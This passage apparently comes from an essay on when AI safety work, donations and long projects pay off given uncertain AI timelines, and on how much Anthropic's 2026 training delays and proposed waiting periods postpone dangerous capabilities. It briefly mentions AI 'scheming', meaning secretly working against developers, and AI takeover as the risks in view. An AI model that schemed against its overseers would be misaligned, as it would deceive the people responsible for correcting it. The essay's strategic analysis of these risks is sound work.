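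Cotton-Barratt's second model also implies that delay makes work less valuable. If work attracts more work, a researcher-year is worth 1/h when someone does it, and h grows by 21% a year. Doing the same work a year later is therefore worth 17% less, even if the deadline is certain to be far away. Cutting a tonne of CO2 a year later is worth only about 1% less.

### What one person should do this year

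The strongest reason to wait is the risk of working on the wrong problem, which Ord attributed to "nearsightedness" about distant dangers. Early researchers may also do work that others would have done anyway, and later researchers may have tools that make the same work much easier. When Ord wrote in 2014, the median expert in an FHI survey gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, which left plenty of time to learn what the real problems were. Someone choosing a project in 2026 can test it on capable AI systems, so the disadvantage of starting now should be much smaller than it was in 2014, especially for work on AI that may arrive soon.

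Ord also gave four reasons to do certain kinds of work early. He called the first "course setting", finding out whether the field is going in the wrong direction. Its value depends on how much work is still to come. At 21% growth, technical safety researchers will do about 4,800 researcher-years of work between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. An argument that moves 1% of this effort from useless projects to useful ones adds 48 researcher-years of useful work, but by the end of 2030 it is too late to redirect any of that effort. Anyone who thinks the field is making a serious mistake should therefore make the case this year, before starting a long project.

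"Self-improvement" includes education, better time management and political influence. It is worthwhile only if enough working time remains afterwards. Suppose a year of training makes a researcher 20% more productive. The researcher then needs five years of work to make up for the lost year, so the training is worth taking if AI arrives in 2040 but not in 2030. A two-week course with the same effect makes up for the lost time in about ten weeks.

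Ord expected the largest gains from growth. He thought an hour spent persuading others to join early could lead to a hundred hours of work later. But he warned that very rapid growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. For an experienced researcher in 2026, supervising two newcomers may still achieve more than writing another paper, provided they learn quickly enough to contribute before the deadline.

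The last reason is "serial depth", the number of steps that people must do one after another. However many builders work on a skyscraper, they can't start the tenth storey before they finish the ninth. A researcher who knows that a project has several such steps should begin the first one now, even if most of the money and staff will arrive later. Ord was least certain about this point, and the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

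He expected specific research to lose most of its value if people did it decades too early, but he guessed that work on growth or course setting in 2014 might be worth ten times as much as usual. Good career advice would therefore change over the decades, from building the movement, to gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, to specialist technical work. If AI arrives around 2030, it is already time for technical work.

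Cotton-Barratt accepted most of this but thought Ord's advice gave too little weight to early deadlines. In the discussion of Ord's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, one participant expected work aimed at short timelines to transfer well if AI comes later, but work aimed at long timelines to transfer less well if AI comes soon. If that is right, someone who is unsure of the date should favour projects that would be useful soon.

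Forethought adds that people who contribute work should plan for different timelines from people who contribute money. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably reduce takeover risk most by preparing for short timelines. Donors will struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well if AI arrives very soon, because there will be little time to start organisations and train people, so Forethought advises them to think more about dates around 2035.

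### Spending now or investing until later

A donor can invest money now and spend it in 2035, but nobody can store this year's labour until then. *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (Dickens, 2020) found in several simple models that giving later looked better if the movement was not growing and no outsiders were spending on the problem. Giving now looked better when others' spending was growing. If returns to total spending are logarithmic, a donation's value depends on its share of the total, and that share rises only if the donor's investments grow faster than everyone else's spending.

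Michael Dickens added an unknown deadline in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021). Donors start with a fixed amount of money and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. The rest earns interest. At an unknown date, AGI arrives. If people have done enough research by then, everyone survives and the remaining money pays for other good things. Otherwise everyone dies. The donors maximise

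Σ P(T = s) × F(W(s)) × log K(s), summed over all dates s

where P(T = s) is the probability that AGI arrives on date s, F(W(s)) is the chance that the research done by then is enough, and K(s) is the money left. Spending more raises F but lowers K.

With a median AGI arrival date of 2050, the best plan in the model was for donors to spend at most about 3% of their money a year. If the median was a century away, the best plan was to spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. Even with a median only ten years away, it was to spend no more than 5% a year. These low rates depend on the value of money after AGI. In an earlier version of the model, which counted only the chance of survival, the best plan was to spend much more each decade and sometimes the entire budget.

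Dickens later returned to the question with a personal charitable fund to give away. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026) assumes that the money will no longer matter once AI transforms the world. It also assumes that, if the date were known, the donor would give the same amount every year until then. For a date five years away, that means 20% a year, and for one ten years away it means 10%. A donor who thinks the two dates equally likely should treat half the fund in each way, and so give 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year. In general,

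share to give in year t = Σ P(T = s) ÷ s, summed over all dates s from year t onwards

With a median of seven years until the deadline, the donor gives about 20% of the original fund in the first year and less each year after. The model leaves out interest and the difficulty of the problem, and it assumes that the donor prefers equal yearly gifts. The rate is much higher partly because the timeline is shorter and partly because the model treats money as worthless after the deadline.

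*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) found that the best spending rate for donors as a group varies widely with the date of AGI and the difficulty of safety. Its model divides spending between research and influence over AI developers. If safety was hard, the best rate over the rest of the 2020s averaged about 35% of donors' money a year with a median AGI date of 2030, but only about 6.5% with a median of 2050. In most cases the best plan was only 5% to 15% better than spending whatever the money earned each year. A reliable warning shortly before AGI made a larger difference, improving the result by 36% if it allowed donors to spend 10% of their money in the final six months.

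In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson reject the idea that donors must spend everything before AGI. The title refers to a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They think investments could grow 10 to 100 times, and that donors could then pay AI systems to do work for which they can't hire enough people today. The case for saving is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that learning to give well takes real-world experience, which more AI labour couldn't speed up.

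Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that other donors' investments will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, others may be giving $1 trillion a year, and the donor's share falls to about 1%. This is the 1/W argument applied to money. Manifund thinks a large donor should give 30% to 50% before the end of 2029, compared with about 5% in a draft by MacAskill. The argument is convincing for problems that everyone will want to fund later, but weaker for problems that other donors will continue to ignore.

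### If returns are not logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt warned that much depends on logarithmic returns. If an extra unit were worth 1/√W instead of 1/W, the resource ratio of 10 would count as only 3.2, and the first model would give

0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2 ≈ 1.05

The advantage of working on AI soon would almost disappear. If each unit of work were worth the same no matter how much others did, work on AI later would be three times as valuable as work done soon (a soon-to-later ratio of 0.33).

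Cook and Corlouer assumed an S-shaped curve, on which work achieves little at first, then a lot, and finally little again. They calculated the chance of success for different amounts of starting money. The last column shows the average gain from one row to the next.

| Starting money | Chance of success | Gain per extra $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 3% | |
| $40 million | 4% | 0.36 percentage points |
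| $400 million | 9% | 0.13 percentage points |
| $4 billion | 32% | 0.06 percentage points |
| $40 billion | 67% | 0.01 percentage points |

With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in money would add the same number of percentage points, and the gain per $10 million would fall by a factor of ten from row to row. In this model it falls by a factor of only two to six. Additional money is still worth more when there is less of it, but the effect is weaker than Cotton-Barratt assumed.

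But on the flat lower part of an S-curve, a little extra work hardly helps. If AI arrives before anyone gets past that part, preparing for a later date may be better even if the later date is less likely. Cook and Corlouer found that preparing for the later date was rarely the best plan. In one case where it did make sense, the chance of success was low at first but could rise steeply within a few decades, other catastrophes were unlikely in the meantime, and influence over AI developers either did not matter much or would not become much harder to gain.

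### If work does not add up

All these models use a running total, which treats a year spent on one approach as equal to a year spent on any other. Wu separates the quality of an approach from the difficulty of the problem. Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. Work on a sound approach succeeds at an average rate of once a year if the problem is easy and once in ten years if it is hard. Work on an unsound approach never succeeds.

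After a year without success, the chance that the approach is sound falls from 50% to 39%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises to 58%. The researcher then tries a different approach for a year and fails again. This makes it more likely that the problem is hard, so the first failure is weaker evidence against the first approach, and the chance that it is sound rises slightly, to 40%. Wu proves that the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones, whereas a researcher who knew the difficulty would never return to an abandoned approach.

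A year of failed work can therefore be valuable, but only if other researchers hear about it. Publishing a negative result may save another team a year on the same approach. If ten teams each spend a year on the same unsound approach without telling anyone, they add ten years to the total research effort but teach the field no more than one team would. Someone choosing a project should ask how much work others have done on that particular approach, as well as on AI safety in general.

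AI labour could break the link between the amount of work and progress more completely. If people and AI systems together did ten times as much research by 2040 as people would do alone, and all of it counted, a year of one person's work aimed at that date would be worth a tenth as much. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some of this research is hard to check. The research aims to estimate the probability that the next AI system is not "scheming", or secretly working against its developers, and parts of that estimate depend on judgements that people cannot easily verify. If only verified results count, people who can check the work become more valuable as AI systems do more research.

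### More than one problem and more than one date

Safety may also require solving several problems at once. Suppose it depends on both preventing an AI takeover and stopping a small group from using AI to seize power, and each effort has an independent 50% chance of success. Raising either chance by one percentage point then raises the chance of overall success by half a point. Researchers do more good on the problem where their work raises the chance of success more, which is often the one fewer people are studying.

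There may also be more than one deadline. If dangerous systems arrive in 2028, 2032 and 2036, and each carries a third of the total risk, a solution finished in 2030 is too late for the first system but can still prevent two-thirds of the risk. The dates are also fixed in the models, although AI developers can postpone them.

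## Projects that take years to pay off

A project starts to help only when it takes effect, which can be long after someone starts it. The time in between is its *lead time*. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord says that after writing *The Precipice*, his book about the biggest risks to humanity, he thought AI was moving too fast for him to write another. A book needs about five years to have much effect, because the author must plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for it to come out and then allow another year or more for it to influence people. Ord now thinks he gave this argument too much weight.

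### The break-even for a book

Ord's deadline is *transformative AI*, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. He gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. A new book would therefore have an 80% chance of being in time. If V is what the book is worth in time, Q is the value of work that pays off at once, and a late book is worth nothing, the book is the better choice when

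0.8 × V > Q, which means V > 1.25 × Q

In general, a project must be 1 ÷ P(in time) times as good as work that pays off at once.

A factor of 1.25 is easy to beat, since a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. In 2009 he and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord thinks this has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have. But he chose an example that succeeded, and many new organisations never grow, so an estimate of V also has to include that risk.

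Ord also thinks that direct work on AI safety is worth more now, while few people do it, and that this can matter more than the risk of being late. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, with the field growing at 21% a year, work that takes effect in five years is worth 39% as much as the same work today. The book would then have to be 3.2 times as good as immediate work, more because the field is growing than because of the deadline.

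### Forecasts of different milestones

The 80% comes from Ord's forecast, and many people expect powerful AI much sooner. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. Jurkovic expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027, and fears that after that, in many possible futures, it will be too late to prevent a catastrophe. Jurkovic therefore urges people to do work that can pay off within 6 to 12 months, such as lobbying AI companies to slow down or measuring how much of their research AI already does.

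Much of the recent shift towards earlier dates comes from one report. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated in November 2026 that the company's progress was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large a speedup by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they have not worked out why their earlier model was wrong, which is a reason for caution about the new dates.

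The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed position. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics in which AI has advanced fastest, because companies can test whether a proposed improvement works without a new theory. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow.

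Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil doubted that AI systems with a fixed supply of chips and data could improve themselves much before the gains ran out, but the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, thought an explosion of self-improvement more likely than not within a few years. The longest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events.

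| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028, without a slowdown |
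| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Runaway improvement of AI by AI | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2047, if it comes this century |
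| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050, if it comes this century |

Some of these forecasts are compatible because they concern different events. AI could take over a company's research in 2027 and still be unable to do every office job in 2035. Ord gave a reason for such a gap in a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin. Even a superintelligent system might be like a brilliant graduate with no work experience when first deployed, and could need from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

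*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other events that people may mean by "timelines", including the point after which human decisions no longer make a practical difference. Which event matters depends on the project. A method for checking the work of automated AI researchers has to be ready before a company relies on them. A book written to influence legislators can come out later, as long as legislators still have some control over what happens.

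The survey's late dates probably deserve less weight than the number of respondents suggests. The institute polled its panels in April and May, months before METR's report. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Still, a person can underestimate progress over 18 months and be right that replacing professionals in every office job will take decades. Mowshowitz thinks the dates have moved in the right direction, but that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

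### The chance of finishing in time

Most of these forecasters gave only one or two numbers, so comparing lead times requires a guess about the rest of the distribution. Ord observes that published forecasts tend to have the same shape, stretched by different amounts. His own has a median of 12 years and a 10% chance that AI arrives within three. According to *Broad Timelines*, Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026 had a median of four years and a 10% chance within one. In both cases there is a 10% chance that AI arrives in the first quarter of the median time. A simple curve with this property is

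odds that AI has arrived after t years = (t ÷ m)^1.585

where m is the median in years. The odds are even at the median and fall by a factor of three each time t halves, so the chance is 25% at half the median time and 10% at a quarter of it. With Ord's median, the curve gives 20% at five years, which matches his own figure.

The table applies this curve to three of the medians. Jurkovic's is the short forecast, about 15 months away, Ord's is the middle one, and the Forecasting Research Institute experts' is the long one, about 24 years away. Each column shows the chance of finishing before the milestone named at the top.

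| Lead time | Short (superintelligence) | Middle (transformative AI) | Long (AI better than most professionals in every office job) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 81% | 99% | over 99% |
| 2 years | 32% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 years | 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 10 years | 4% | 57% | 80% |

The 10% and 4% in the short column may be somewhat too low, because the curve leaves only a 10% chance that AI will take more than four times the median. Kokotajlo left the same chance that it would take more than 25 years, which was over six times his median.

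A six-month project has a good chance of being in time on all three forecasts. A five-year project, such as a book, has to be ten times as good as immediate work on the short forecast, 1.25 times as good on the middle one and 1.1 times as good on the long one. Someone who finds Jurkovic and Ord equally convincing, and who thinks superintelligence would transform the world at once, should average the two probabilities. That gives the book a 45% chance of being in time, so it must be 2.2 times as good as immediate work. Averaging the two medians instead would give 61%, which is too high because it ignores how likely the very early dates are. A writer with an exceptionally good idea for a book could therefore give Jurkovic's forecast a 50% chance of being right and still decide to write the book.

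Someone can use the same figures to decide whether to spend longer improving a project. On Ord's forecast, extending a five-year project to ten years is worthwhile if each extra year raises its eventual value by more than about 7%. On the short forecast, extending a six-month project to two years is worthwhile only if its value grows by about 85% a year.

Quick projects can go out of date, which the table doesn't account for. Ord notes that if AI transforms the world in 2035, the United States will be in the presidential term after next, and other companies may be in the lead. Suppose advice on this year's legislation helps only if transformative AI arrives before 2035, which has about a 40% chance on Ord's forecast. A book that stays relevant has an 80% chance of being in time, so it would be worth twice as much as the advice if both were equally useful in the cases where they helped.

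An author can also reduce the risk by delivering part of the work early. If essays published after two years achieve half of the book's effect, the project keeps 21% of its value under the short forecast instead of 10%, and 87% under Ord's instead of 80%.

Someone who starts a long project will learn more about the deadline along the way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of AI that matters more to a company than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Over a five-year project, forecasts will shift by that much many times, in both directions. The project is safer if the person can stop after a year and still have something useful to publish.

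### When late work still has some value

So far a late project has counted for nothing, but some of its value may survive. The *residual value*, r, is the share that survives if someone finishes the project after the deadline. The expected value is then

V × [P(in time) + r × P(late)]

If r is 50%, Ord's book keeps 90% of its value instead of 80%, and its break-even falls from 1.25 to 1.1. On the short forecast, the same r raises the expected value from 10% to 55% of V and lowers the break-even from 10 to 1.8. The sooner people expect AI, the more their choice of project depends on r. If the 1.5 °C limit is the deadline, preventing a tonne of CO2 has an r close to 1.

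Three projects with invented values illustrate how r can change a ranking. If finished in time, a six-month assessment of an AI company's safety measures is worth 1, a two-year research project is worth 2, and a five-year book is worth 3. The table gives their expected values on the short forecast.

| Residual value r | Six-month assessment | Two-year research project | Five-year book |
|---|---|---|---|
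| 0 | **0.81** | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 10% | **0.83** | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 0.85 | **0.92** | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 1.32 | **1.65** |

The assessment is the best choice if r is below about 14%, the research project if r is between 14% and 26%, and the book if r is higher. On Ord's forecast, the book is best whatever r is. So two people who agree about the date can disagree about which project is best because they value late work differently, but only if they expect AI soon.

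Real projects have different values of r. A book urging companies not to build superintelligence loses nearly all its value once they have built it, while a book about how to share the wealth from AI might find more readers afterwards. Ord expects transformative AI to disrupt most plans that would pay off after it arrives, which suggests that r is low for typical projects. Each project's r is also an average over very different futures. If there is a 50% chance that late work is worthless and a 50% chance that it keeps 40% of its value, r is 20%.

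### One project each

A person can usually do only one large project at a time, but a community can do hundreds. Suppose 100 people work on AI safety, and AI has a 75% chance of arriving early and a 25% chance of arriving late. For each case, the first 50 people to prepare each add 0.8 percentage points to the chance of success in that case, and the next 50 each add 0.2 points. Work on one case does not help with the other.

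If all 100 prepare for early AI, they have a 50% chance of success if it comes early and none if it comes late, or 37.5% overall. If they split evenly, they have a 40% chance in either case. The even split is better unless the chance of early arrival is above 80%.

Now suppose that 80 of the 100 people are already preparing for early AI and 20 for late AI, and one more person joins. Preparing for early AI would add 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 percentage points to the overall chance of success, and preparing for late AI would add 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. The newcomer should therefore prepare for late AI, even though early AI is three times as likely. If each group had 50 people, the newcomer should prepare for early AI, which would add 0.15 points, compared with 0.05 for late AI.

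Ord recommends this kind of specialisation. In the interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at AI arriving early has special advantages, because it is more concrete and society is least prepared for early arrival. But he rejected the advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. A person can reasonably bet on one date, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat that date as certain and for everyone to make the same bet. Skills matter too. A well-connected lobbyist may achieve a lot in six months, while a new doctoral student may do more good by finishing the degree.

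Ord thinks that governments do far too little to prepare for early AI, but that people who already work on AI safety may focus on it too much. He sees many more calls for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, and he suspects that the field undervalues projects that need five years or more. He is unsure, because it is hard to know what everyone in the field is working on. He also fears that the public will stop listening if a widely publicised year passes without incident. Critics of climate deadlines have a similar fear about 2030.

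Jurkovic has nearly the opposite complaint, that most nontechnical people in AI safety are not doing work likely to pay off within 6 to 12 months. Both could be right, because Ord is partly describing what people call for, whereas Jurkovic is describing what they do, and a two-year project is short by Ord's standard but too long by Jurkovic's. Counting the field's current projects by lead time would show how much of the disagreement is about facts. The rest comes from their different forecasts, and Mowshowitz proposes a test that doesn't require choosing between them. A plan is bad if it either assumes that nothing decisive will happen in 2027 or has no fallback in case nothing does.

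## Anthropic's delays of 2026 and the value of buying time

Someone deciding whether to start a five-year book has to take the arrival date of powerful AI more or less as given, but the people who run AI companies can change it because they decide when to train each model and what to use it for. *Buying time* means moving that date later so that everyone's work has more time to make a difference. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model, and within two days other researchers had estimated how much time this would buy.

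### Two delays and a proposed law

Anthropic put off pretraining the model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what its developers intend. The company also wanted better security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

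Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. He called this an experiment, and he wants a law that makes every company wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with a government agency free to extend the period. The law would slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better AI models, before it can run without human involvement.

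Amodei still opposes a general pause. He thinks it is unworkable, would deprive people of great benefits, and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

### How six weeks can turn into three days

When an AI company delays one training run, it can continue other work in the meantime, so its overall progress may be set back by much less time than the delay itself. Lifland reports that in the computer model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

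Anthropic delayed a large training run but kept doing research, so the January run will use better training methods that its researchers find in the meantime. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this kind of backlog of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang". It is one reason annawang would restrict what companies do with a new model but let them train the next one.

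The real delay may be even shorter. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later training stages anyway. Another reader doubted that the company would announce a sham pause, because an employee would probably expose it.

A waiting period slows the research itself, because Anthropic's staff and their AI agents have to make do with the previous model. Suppose the previous model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, the company gets through what would take 11.2 days with the new one, so the wait costs 2.8 days. These losses add up as one model follows another. If every small improvement reaches the researchers L days late, then

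total delay ≈ L × ln(speed of research at the milestone ÷ speed of research today)

By this rough formula, a 14-day wait postpones a milestone by 14 days if research is by then 2.7 times as fast as today, and by 28 days if it is 7.4 times as fast.

More detailed models give delays of a similar size. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods of two lengths would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They too attribute the modest delays to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of a stricter measure that would let companies use at most 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable. In the table, the superintelligence figures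 are from Gould and Bostock, the last row is from Larsen and Dean, and the rest are from Lifland.

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining one model six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
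| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Runaway improvement of AI by AI | About a year |

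The same wait delays later milestones more, because AI speeds up research more by the time they arrive. Longer waits, however, add less delay per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 2.6 days, but each day of a 60-day wait postpones it by 2.1. With a longer wait, research accelerates more slowly, so the newest model is never as far ahead of the one in use.

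Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler calculation. He assumed that after six more generations of models, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI from taking control, and that nobody made any progress during the waits. The total delay is then 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half as large, mainly because they assume research continues during the waits. Häggström chose assumptions generous to Anthropic and thinks six generations may be far too many.

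All these estimates are very uncertain. Lifland describes his figures as the medians of wide distributions. For the 60- to 90-day wait, he also generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, while Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models. The dates are even less certain. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model and changed one assumption, about how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a promising result has real value. The date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work moved from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is longer than any delay in the table. But each delay is the difference between two runs of a model with the same assumptions, so errors in the dates partly cancel out.

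A cap on computing power takes effect immediately, while a waiting period achieves little until AI does much of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) would therefore ideally combine the two.

### Three days for a thousand researchers

If someone delays the deadline by m days, p researchers each get m more days to work. The delay is worth more than n days of one's own work when

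m × p > n

About a thousand people work on AI safety, so a three-day delay adds 3,000 researcher-days, or about eight researcher-years. A person choosing between a year of research and a year of trying to buy time would add as much research by delaying the deadline by 365 ÷ 1,000 days, which is less than nine hours. Postponing a tonne of CO2 has no such effect, since it doesn't make anyone else's cuts more useful.

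Extra time also allows some projects that would have been late to finish before superintelligence. On Jurkovic's forecast, a year's delay would raise a two-year project's chance of finishing in time from 32% to 59%. A three-day delay would raise it by only about 0.15 percentage points.

These figures may understate the value of the six weeks inside Anthropic. Some security and alignment work has to be done before the company starts pretraining its next model, and Anthropic has postponed that deadline by the full 42 days. If 100 employees (an invented number) use the time for such work, they gain 4,200 researcher-days, more than the whole field gains from a three-day delay.

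### Who moved the deadline?

Hardly anyone can delay an AI company alone. If q is the chance that one person's effort makes the difference between a delay and no delay, the condition becomes

q × m × p > n

If an employee had a 1 in 100 chance of bringing about the three-day delay, the expected gain was 30 researcher-days. An afternoon spent arguing for the delay was then an excellent use of time, but an employee who spent three months on it would have done more good by doing research of average quality instead.

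The same reasoning applies to the open letter described in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. If the letter raised the chance of a 60-day waiting period by one percentage point, it was worth 1% of 126 days for each of 1,000 researchers. That is 1,260 researcher-days, or a little over a day per signature. One more signature probably adds less than the average, but signing takes only a few minutes.

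Other companies can undo part of a delay, because the deadline arrives when the first company reaches a dangerous capability. Suppose Anthropic would get there on 1 July and a rival on 11 July. If Anthropic alone slows down by three days, the deadline moves back three days, but if it slows down by a month, the deadline moves back only ten days and the rival takes the lead.

One of StanislavKrym's readers used invented probabilities to explain why Anthropic might refuse to stop alone. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then double the risk of a bad outcome from 20% to 40%. Häggström rejects this kind of reasoning. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He wants the companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness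 of the danger.

Their disagreement depends largely on whether other companies would follow. If a general halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, then on the reader's figures, stopping would be worthwhile for Anthropic only if it had at least a 57% chance of causing such a halt. That seems a lot to expect from one company's example. But for someone who thinks a rival would be no more dangerous than Anthropic, even a small chance would be enough. A waiting period that covers every company avoids the problem, at least within one country.

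### Whether the last days are worth more

The days gained by a delay in November come just before the deadline, when researchers will have the most capable models to study. Amodei thinks this makes time much more valuable now than it was in 2023, when others first called for a pause. AI models at that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He sees today's models as an almost endless source of insight.

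The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded FHI, makes this idea more precise in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposes that safety researchers make moderate progress until the first system capable of AGI exists. Progress is then very fast for a few weeks or months, because they can examine the real system and use it to help with their work, and it stays fast for about another year. It then returns to its earlier rate for several years and finally becomes very slow. A short pause after the system exists is therefore usually worth more than an equally short delay before it.

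By that standard, Anthropic's 14-day wait is better timed than its six-week pretraining delay. The wait starts when the company has a new model to test, and it gives the testers a head start over the people who would use the model to build its successor. The pretraining delay comes before there is a new model to examine, but it does give people time to fix security first, which matters if someone might steal the weights as soon as they exist.

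Days near the deadline could also be worth less. Many projects will already have finished or failed, and a human researcher's extra day may add little once AI systems do most of the research. A long project can't use three unexpected days unless it is almost finished. But some research must be done one step at a time, and a delay helps it in a way that hiring more people can't.

A company can also increase safety work without moving the deadline. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial risk is lower. The best policy that also slowed capabilities research reduced the chance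 by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on how safety research turns computing power into knowledge, which nobody has measured well. They suggest that people who want to buy time should compare it with increasing safety work in the time available.

### How much time would be enough?

Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. If each day of a longer wait postponed superintelligence by as much as each day of the 60-day wait in their model, a one-year postponement would take a wait of about 174 days. The real figure would be higher because longer waits postpone it by less per day.

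Lifland wants many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI systems. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Larsen and Dean also think the year their proposal might gain would not be enough, and they would use it to set up something more durable.

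The logarithmic curve shows what the two sides would have to believe. Suppose again that the problem needs between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and that technical researchers will have done 9,000 by 2030, which gives a 49% chance of success. The total grows by about 21% in a year, so a year's delay raises the chance by

ln(1.21) ÷ ln(10,000) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

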